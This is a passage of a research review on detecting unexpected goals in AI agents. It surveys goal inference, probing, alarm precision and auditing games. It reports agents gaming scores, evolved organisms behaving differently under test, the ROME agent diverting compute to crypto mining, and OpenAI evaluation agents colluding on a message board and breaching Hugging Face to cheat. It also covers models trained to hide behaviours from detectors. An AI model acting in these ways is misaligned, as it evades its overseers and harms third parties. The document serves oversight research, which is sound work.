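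Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reporting that Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. In related tests with survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

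Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever event it stood for, and argued that this expressed an indifference the question did not allow. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the utilities fit better. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put them in the middle of software logs. This is good evidence that the ranking isn't just a result of how the questions were worded. But all these variations still forced the model to choose. A model that would answer "neither" if it could may slightly favour one option when it has to choose, and the method then includes that slight preference in the utilities it estimates.

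For a designer, it matters more whether the preferences affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of three other models compared the work without being told which outcome each piece was meant to fund.

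Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. Zhou and Ackerman had checked that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. When they urged the models to try hard, the work won 76.8% of the time. The models did respond to some consequences, since work that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done with no promised outcome.

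This is strong evidence against treating the rankings as goals that drive everything a model does, but weaker evidence that they never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused. The preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks, but a person can also prefer one charity to another without writing better essays for it. If a goal is a ranking that predicts behaviour in changed circumstances, these rankings seem to qualify in some circumstances and not in others. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several studies in which models' choices did not match their stated values.

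### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

Behaviour depends on what an agent believes as well as what it wants. A CoinRun agent might run to the wall because it wants to reach the wall, or because it wants a coin and has learned that coins are always there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much this uncertainty limits prediction. They assume that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, that the observer knows the agent's utility, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. Even under these favourable assumptions, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

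Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and a second drug now fixes every patient's blood pressure at the high value. They construct two models of how the body works that agree on everything observed before the second drug. In one, 80% of patients will now recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the other, 40% will recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The AI might have learned either model, so nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

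If recovery has a utility of 1, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 must lie between −1 and 1. The observations narrow this range slightly, to between −0.4 and 0.8. The new range still includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. In other examples, it might exclude zero, particularly if the new situation was already common in training. However, Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows that the environment has changed but not how.

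An unexpected goal makes prediction harder still. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the measurement its designers chose. If the two could be unrelated, the range goes back to −1 to 1. If a good measurement implies health by the AI's standard at least 90% of the time, the range narrows to −0.64 to 0.82. So the observer can predict something about an agent with an unknown goal only by assuming that the goal resembles the intended one, which is what a detector is supposed to check.

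These limits apply to passive observation, but designers can also intervene. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. In CoinRun, the designer could train the agent a little further with the coin in plain view somewhere new. If its goal had always been to get the coin and it was only mistaken about where to find it, it might correct itself quickly. A quick correction would not be conclusive, because the extra training could also change the agent's goal.

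### Assumptions the data cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's result, described earlier, is more severe. Any behaviour fits any goal if the observer is free to choose how the agent plans, and preferring simple explanations does not help. They add that without further assumptions, an observer who guesses a reward function and optimises it may incur at least half the maximum possible loss under the true one.

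People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they hope that a few will be enough to infer goals from behaviour. The assumptions vary between cultures. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

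MEG relies on assumptions of this kind, mainly that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. A designer who requires a positive $\beta$ also assumes that the agent does not deliberately pursue the opposite of what it wants. Both assumptions seem reasonable for most trained agents, but the CliffWorld agent that slipped at random violated the first, and its score for the correct goal fell sharply. Researchers can check how often such assumptions fail by testing models in which they have planted a known objective.

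Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese or any cheese. In another, two mice compete for one piece, and a mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. MEG treats the rest of the world as an environment with fixed rules, but the second mouse reacts to what it thinks the first is planning. As the number of possible decisions grows, it quickly becomes impractical to calculate what each mouse should do. This is a problem for agents that negotiate or trade with one another.

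Their broader claim is less damaging in practice. They are open to the view that these measures are useful tools as long as people state the assumptions behind them. Two designers who chose different outcomes to measure might get different scores for the same agent, but they could still agree that it will run past a coin in the next level. Measuring the distance between goals also makes the cheese problem somewhat less serious. "This cheese" and "any cheese" would be close together in most situations, and the designer can look for those where they are far apart.

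### Looking inside the agent

If behaviour alone cannot distinguish an agent's beliefs from its goals, its internal state might. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about this too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but the classifier did no better than guessing. They suggest that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no common pattern. The experiment used simple networks and examined only their weights, so it is weak evidence about what researchers can learn from a larger model's activity while it runs.

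Arghal and colleagues looked at that activity in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that collected a useless key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest were towards the key. The prompt could explain this behaviour without a second goal. The model had read how keys and doors work and that it must pick up the key before it could open a door, so it might have collected the key as a precaution.

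Arghal and colleagues used small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The probes identified up to about 76% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the target within two squares of their actual positions, but they were poor at finding walls. The researchers used other probes to read the model's plan. Just before the model gave its answer, these probes predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted its next five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

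More than half of the model's wrong moves would have been sensible if the reconstructed maps were what the model believed about the grid. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall, at about 87% compared with 82.5% for the maps. Some of the errors in the maps must therefore come from the probes rather than the model, so a designer who excused every wrong move that fitted the map would excuse too many.

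To test whether the model used the information the probes had found, the researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the target was somewhere else. Changing a single layer never altered the model's move in 456 attempts, but changing all the layers together always did. The information apparently sits in many layers at once, so a probe can read it from one layer even though changing that layer alone has no effect.

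Probing therefore revealed more about the model's beliefs than about its goals. The probes located the target named in the prompt, but they did not discover an unexpected one, and they had no category for keys or doors. Adding a category for doors would allow a useful test of the 17% of runs with the useless key. If the probes found a door in the model's representation of a grid without doors, the detour would look like a mistake about the maze. If they found no door, an attraction to keys would become more likely, although the model might still have been following its instructions too cautiously.

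## What was found when agents did things nobody asked for

Researchers who test agents with useless keys choose the task and can run it again, but for surprises outside such tests they have only the records somebody happened to keep. For each case below, this section covers what people expected, what happened, who or what noticed, and whether the surprise was about the agent's abilities or its goal. It also includes which measure could have flagged the case and from what data, though these answers are inferences because in almost every case nobody computed the measure.

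### Creatures that fell over and programs that played dead

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) received 90 submissions from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and published 32 anecdotes. They treat surprise as dependent on what the experimenter expected, and warn readers against judging it in hindsight.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some very tall creatures did almost ten times better, and Krcah found out why by watching them. Each had a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

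Krcah expected his creatures to jump, but they somersaulted. This was a capability surprise if the expected goal was a high score, because they reached it in a way he had not thought of. If the expected goal was a jump, they were doing something else. The fault lay in the score, so this is specification gaming. A forecast of the scores would probably have flagged the tenfold improvement, but it would also have flagged a creature that jumped extremely well. Recording whether the centre of gravity rose would have helped to distinguish the two.

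In another experiment, programs earned a better score the closer their output came to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the test gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing. There is no evidence in the account that this program would have deleted files in other circumstances, so an accident explains the deletion at least as well as a goal does. A detector that looked only at scores would have flagged the right generation, but it would also have flagged all the other programs. A log of file changes would have shown which program deleted the files.

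Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria eventually discovered that the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs, which were always the same, and to stop copying during the test.

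He made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Some organisms then only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a fair chance of looking slow in the test and being fast afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed down each line of descent.

This was a capability surprise because the researcher had not expected the organisms to be able to tell a test from normal life. Their faster copying was less surprising, since he was already trying to suppress it. The useful data were the copying speeds outside the test, because a novelty or value measure that used only test results would have shown nothing unusual about these organisms.

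In all three stories, someone saw a suspicious number and then looked at the behaviour that produced it. The collection cannot show how often people missed such behaviour, because they could submit only the surprises they had noticed.

### Predicting goals from an agent's training

Designers who forecast an agent's behaviour better are surprised less often. Brown and Young found that their maze agents had fairly consistent preferences among coloured shapes, and they tried to predict those preferences from the agents' training alone. To do this, they expanded their collection to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

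Their model gives each colour and shape a weight, and an object's value depends on the weights of its features. Training on an object raises the weights until its value reaches a fixed level $L$. In a simplified version, where every feature is equally easy to learn and an object's value is its colour weight plus its shape weight, each round of training adds

$$\Delta w = \frac{L - v}{2}$$

to both weights, where $v$ is the object's value before that round.

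Suppose $L$ is 2, all weights start at 0, and the agent trains first on a red diamond. "Red" and "diamond" each rise to 1. The agent then trains on a red cross, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. This is 1 short of $L$, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "cross" to 0.5. The red cross is now worth 2, but the red diamond is worth 2.5. By the formula given earlier for choices between two objects, the agent would pick the red diamond, its old goal, 62% of the time.

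A designer who looked only at the latest training might have given the old goal a 5% chance. The agent's choice of that goal would then have a surprisal of 4.3 bits, compared with 0.7 bits for a designer who used the whole history. The real agents might not show this exact reversal, because some features were much easier to learn than others. Crosses had by far the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

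The full model allows for these differences, and also for training on one feature changing the value of another. In 87.7% of pairs, excluding near ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A version that considered only the last round of training was right in 77.3%, and one that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well overall as the full model, at 87.1%. These percentages come from the data used to fit the models, but the full model's prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when Brown and Young tested it on training histories they had held back, compared with 0.368 for random guessing.

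So a designer who expected these agents to behave haphazardly, or to pursue only their latest target, would have been surprised by their goals. The designer could have measured that surprise by calculating surprisal from a simple record of which object each agent reached first. The researchers found the preferences because they had built an experiment to look for them. They used one network design, one kind of maze and at most two rounds of training, so the method is still far from able to forecast the goals of a language model trained in many stages.

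### Agents left without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the task altogether. They gave the coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the system reset the island and the agent's conversation but kept its written notes. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic prompt to continue.

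The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns on the ground and set up cubes as bowling pins. Cloos and colleagues watched replays, drew up a list of activities and had a language model label the transcripts. They had no firm prediction of what the agents would do, so there is no baseline for computing surprisal, and the activities as a whole are neither clearly expected nor clearly a goal surprise.

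The agents' instructions included a file that described the agent as curious and easily bored, but this file is unlikely to explain these activities. Five further agents without the file, and with a shorter prompt, took up about the same range of activities. They still had a place to record techniques and an island full of things to stack, which may have encouraged them. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Of five agents running GPT-5.5, only one reported building a tower, and none of five running Kimi K2.6 reported laying out a ground pattern.

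Cloos and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving the 13 experienced agents and 13 newcomers with empty notes an hour for each of several tasks. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. On average, the experienced agents got 10.3 objects onto the Spire, the island's highest point, and the newcomers got 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

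One discovery was clearly a capability surprise. Six agents found that a block goes much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed. By one agent's measurements, a gentle throw from the ground peaked at a height of 8.8 units, and the same throw mid-jump peaked at 25.6, well above the top of the Spire at 20. After the researchers erased this technique from one agent's notes, landing a block on the Spire took 19 minutes instead of one. Comparing the logged positions with a forecast of how high blocks could go would probably have flagged the first such throw. Agents also learned to make new cubes by throwing the rock hard, but the designers had built that in for them to find. Both discoveries were new to the agents, so an archive of the agents' own behaviour could not have been used to identify which one the designers had not expected.

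Agent 12's drawing is the best candidate for a lasting goal. The agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, reviewing its list of earlier figures and choosing one that was missing, such as a butterfly or a sailboat. A persistence filter would accept "draw something new" as a goal. Agent 12 also never climbed onto a raised platform, but this may not show a lack of interest in climbing. It had wrongly written in its notes that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and had called climbing "a dead end". It may have drawn pictures because it preferred to, or because it thought there was little else to do.

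Deleting the false note and checking whether the agent kept drawing would help settle the question. Cloos and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on another agent, whose notes included the false claim that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them. When they removed that claim, the agent built taller towers.

In an earlier text-only study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could keep notes and message a human operator. In seven runs, the agent invented a project and worked through it. In four, it experimented on its own thinking, such as by trying to predict its next action. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

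The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the model. Agents using GPT-5 or o3 produced projects in every run, and those using Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. A run in which Opus pondered its existence might surprise someone who knew only the overall totals, but not someone who had seen the other two Opus runs. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not real self-awareness.

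Szeider's system included something close to a novelty measure. It used embeddings to compare the agent's reflections across cycles, and sent a note if the similarity exceeded 70% and a stronger one if it exceeded 80%. The notes rarely appeared in runs this short. An agent can apparently stay on one theme for ten cycles while varying its words enough to avoid the threshold, so labelling the agent's activity would probably reveal a persistent interest better than measuring the distance between texts.

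Neither study shows that agents act without prompting, because in both, a program restarted the agent each time it stopped. These agents would fail Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a language-model agent for programming and similar work. The Alibaba-affiliated researchers who built it expected it to practise its tasks inside isolated computers during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the researchers' training servers, and that some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

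The researchers first treated the violations as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred in several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The researchers compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had diverted processors to mining and, in one instance, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or necessary to complete them.

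The researchers had not expected ROME to mine cryptocurrency, but it is much less clear what kind of surprise this was. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reported that ROME acted "spontaneously", a word the researchers also use. The word could describe an agent with a new goal of its own, but strictly it means only that nobody told the agent to do it.

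Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* gave a different explanation, that ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The researchers' account does not include this claim. According to Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say*, the behaviour emerged as the agent explored different ways of interacting with its environment, which would make it a by-product. The researchers' phrase "instrumental side effects" does not show which explanation is right, because "instrumental" implies a means to an end and "side effects" implies a by-product.

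These readings lead to different predictions, which the researchers could test on a saved copy of the agent in a sealed environment:

| Test | Mining is a goal | Mining is a means to reward | Mining is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare rewards with and without mining on the same task | No higher with mining, perhaps lower | Higher, unless the agent is mistaken about what helps | No consistent difference |
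| Give the agent all the computing power and money it could use | Mining continues | Mining becomes rarer | Little change |
| Block the usual way of mining | The agent looks for another way to mine | The agent looks for another way to raise its reward | The agent moves on to something else |
| Change the type of task | Mining appears in many types | Mining appears where extra resources would help | Mining appears where similar commands come up |

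Blocking the usual way of mining is probably the most informative test, because it shows whether the agent will make an effort to reach the same outcome another way. The agent's written reasoning from the mining episodes would also help, if the researchers kept it.

The by-product reading seems to need the fewest assumptions. ROME's training data included code from about a million repositories, some of which may well have contained mining software, and reinforcement learning can strengthen actions that merely accompanied a success. The means-to-reward reading also requires some way for coins to help with a programming task. Preferring the by-product reading is still only a guess, because the researchers' account gives neither the number of mining episodes nor their rewards. The recurring violations also included attempts to reach the internal network, so the mining itself may not have been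 frequent.

The researchers note that their first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves, so a monitor that tracked only reward would probably have missed the mining. A novelty measure might have caught it if the behaviour description included network traffic and processor use. Surprisal would have worked on the same data, since nobody would have given much probability to mining during a programming exercise. The firewall caught the mining without either measure because mining is a familiar abuse of other people's computers and the firewall's operators already knew what to look for. An equally unwanted activity that nobody had seen before might not have matched any of the firewall's rules.

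### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The ROME researchers noticed strange behaviour but had little evidence of its purpose. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had a great deal of written reasoning from its models but was slow to discover what the models were doing.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret answer called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

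Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI investigated on July 19 after a security alert about unusual activity and made the connection the next day, seven days after the last action in the intrusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions.

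A team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report in which OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though the company wrote "should have" in its public post.

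The agents' purpose seems fairly clear in most cases. Hugging Face concluded that the whole breach was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

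Most of these agents were therefore pursuing a high score on OpenAI's task. OpenAI already knew that models sometimes cheat for reward, so the greater surprise was how far they could go to do it. That makes the incident mainly a capability surprise, with the same ambiguity as Krcah's somersaulting creatures, because OpenAI wanted solutions rather than just high scores.

The agents' behaviour looked stranger than it was because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They then read a public description of the evaluation and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so some kept working on Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An observer who knew this, but not what the agents believed, might have inferred that they had finished the task and were now pursuing something else.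 A goal-surprise score would have been high even though the agents were still trying to complete the task.

Some agents may have acquired another goal. OpenAI reports that they stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part, so the same conclusion does not apply to all 1,200. Researchers could test the first group by putting copies of them in a sealed environment, telling them that their own task was over, and seeing whether they kept collecting access for the others.

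Some evidence suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The agents' goals, whatever they were, did not predict their behaviour equally well in both settings.

The independent evidence also has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, although the first message board dated from May. The reviewers relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not always give the real cause of an action.

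Surprisal could probably have flagged the incident early. If OpenAI had recorded a one-in-a-thousand chance that isolated agents would exchange messages, the first exchange in May would have scored about 10 bits. The logs of the service the agents used would have been enough to detect that exchange. A novelty archive that added every run would have been less useful by July, because it might already have held weeks of similar messages.

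The scores were another possible source. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. If correct flags had suddenly arrived for many of them, that would have been as suspicious as the perfect programs that appeared after the target files vanished.

OpenAI also has monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, information that was not available in July. An alert would also have had to reach somebody who understood it, and the observations in May had not reached anyone who understood them.

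## False alarms, missed goals and how to test a detector

People who receive mostly false alerts soon stop reading them, so early warnings help only if they are right reasonably often. How often they are right depends partly on how common the problem is, and agents probably pursue unexpected goals in only a small share of runs.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose designers combine novelty, surprisal and the other measures into a single alarm and monitor a million runs, and agents pursue an unexpected goal in 100 of them. If the alarm goes off in 80% of those 100 runs and in 2% of the rest, it produces 80 true alarms and 19,998 false ones, so only about 0.4% of alarms are correct.

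This last figure is the alarm's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of runs with an unexpected goal, $t$ the share of those that the alarm catches and $f$ the share of other runs that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Catching all 100 runs would raise precision only to 0.5%. Cutting $f$ from 2% to 0.02% instead would leave 200 false alarms and raise precision to 29%.

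A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the designers rerun each flagged case with the coin moved, and this check has the same two error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first alarm's, 64 true alarms and about 400 false ones remain, so 14% of the remaining alarms are correct. But independence is a strong assumption, because two scores computed from the same behaviour description will often be wrong about the same runs. If the second check repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 6,000 would remain and only 1% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

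Computer security has faced the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about 10 a day, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve such a low false alarm rate, and expected security staff to start ignoring every alarm if too many were false.

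Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors of hijacked AI agents, which follow instructions an attacker has planted in what they read. In 11 evaluations of these and similar detectors, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained scored a hijacked run higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right, and if 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% would be.

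Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. For a detector of unexpected goals, runs like the shortcut run would be the hard negatives, and a capable agent may produce many of them.

A low alarm rate is possible in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about one such alert per 10,000 runs. Missed cases are harder to count. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but it may have missed others that employees didn't notice either.

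The invented example also treats every run separately, which wastes information if one agent keeps pursuing the same goal. Suppose the million runs come from 1,000 agents with 1,000 runs each, and one agent produces all 100 bad runs. That agent would set off about 98 alarms, while each of the others would set off about 20, so it would be easy to spot. If 100 agents had one bad run each, they would average about 21 alarms, too close to the usual 20 for anyone to pick them out.

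### Dangerous goals that nobody finds surprising

The alarm in the example misses 20 of the 100 runs, and these misses would not be random. Many people already predict some dangerous goals. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as continued operation and more resources, because these increase an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals. Many designers also know that an agent trained with rewards may seek the reward itself.

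A designer who has read these arguments might give a 30% chance that an agent will try to get more computing power than its task needs. If it does, the surprisal is only 1.7 bits, well below the 4.3 bits for "anything else" in the earlier CoinRun forecast. The score will be lower when designers understand the danger better. Novelty has a similar weakness, because the archive may already contain earlier attempts.

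Designers therefore need a separate check for outcomes that should raise an alarm however likely they seemed, such as an agent disabling its own monitor. This check cannot replace the surprise measures, because it covers only what somebody has thought to list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a programming test in which some agents looked up the correct answer in a project's saved history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, the model rated it not suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick.

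In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad disputes that power-seeking is likely. He agrees that power would help agents achieve many goals but denies that they will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Most people find money useful, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The misgeneralised goals seen in simple systems were mild, and Thorstad expects such goals to become less likely as systems grow more capable. For example, an agent trained on a single game may hoard keys, whereas any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

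Explaining a mistake is different from avoiding it, though, and GPT-OSS-20B still went out of its way for a useless key in some runs. If the sceptics are right that seriously wrong goals are rare, alarms become even less reliable. With 10 bad runs in a million instead of 100, precision in the invented example drops from 0.4% to 0.04%.

### Goals that stay out of the score

An agent may also behave as expected whenever it detects signs that it is being observed. All these measures rely on recorded behaviour, so every score stays low if the agent pursues its other goal only where nobody is recording. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Unexpected goals could go undetected in the same way. Designers can reduce the problem by also monitoring real use and comparing the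 agent's behaviour there with its behaviour in tests.

A detector can also miss a goal when designers train an agent to lower the detector's score. Suppose they penalise a CoinRun agent for ending its run somewhere new. The agent could learn to run to the wall, touch it, and go back to the coin. Its novelty score by end position would be 0, even though it still visited the wall.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a similar separation. They trained models to have hidden behaviours, found that the models often admitted to them when asked, and then trained the models not to admit to them. Afterwards, the models admitted to the behaviours far less often but still showed them. Zhong and colleagues cite a related finding by OpenAI that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning may remove them from the text without removing the intentions.

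A score can also fall because of something irrelevant. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted instructions, the detector described above went from catching 77% of hijacked runs to catching 3%. It had relied heavily on the length of the text that the agents read. (They did not test whether the longer instructions would still have worked on the agents.)

Designers should therefore keep at least one measure out of training. They should also not use it to choose between versions of a model, because discarding every version that scores badly is a slower way of optimising against the score.

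### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers can test a detector with an auditing game, in which they plant an objective in a model and ask investigators who have not been told about it to find it. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

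One technique from that study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another has it continue plain text outside any conversation. Both can reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when answering as an assistant.

Unlike people, AI investigators can replay a game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for looking inside the model and searching its training data.

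AuditBench extends this to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

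An investigator may fail to find a planted behaviour because the model does not clearly show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original model did.

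AuditBench also has no models without hidden behaviours, so it cannot show how often an investigator would wrongly report one. That rate probably depends on the investigator's instructions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an AI auditor to commit to the single most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence was weak, although the auditor could also answer that there was none. Such instructions seem likely to encourage false alarms.

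Human investigators can also accuse innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could identify models that hid their abilities. Two of the five models did so, and three were innocent. Some of the five also had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, meant to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the team flagged all three innocent models and only one of the guilty ones, so 25% of its accusations were correct, compared with an expected 40% from choosing models at random. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. The game tested for hidden abilities rather than unexpected goals, but a novelty score would probably flag the same harmless oddities.

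In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a better result on an easier problem. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two models that were not saboteurs. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent identified only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. Counting alarms for each monitored agent, as suggested above, could fail in the same way if all of them often behave erratically.

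The published results of these games don't show how well a novelty or surprise metric alone identifies the models with planted goals, and there seems to be no other published test of this. Such a test would need models without planted goals, including some that behave oddly, and forecasts that the designers recorded before seeing any runs. It should also include planted goals that the designers expected, to measure how many of those the metrics miss.

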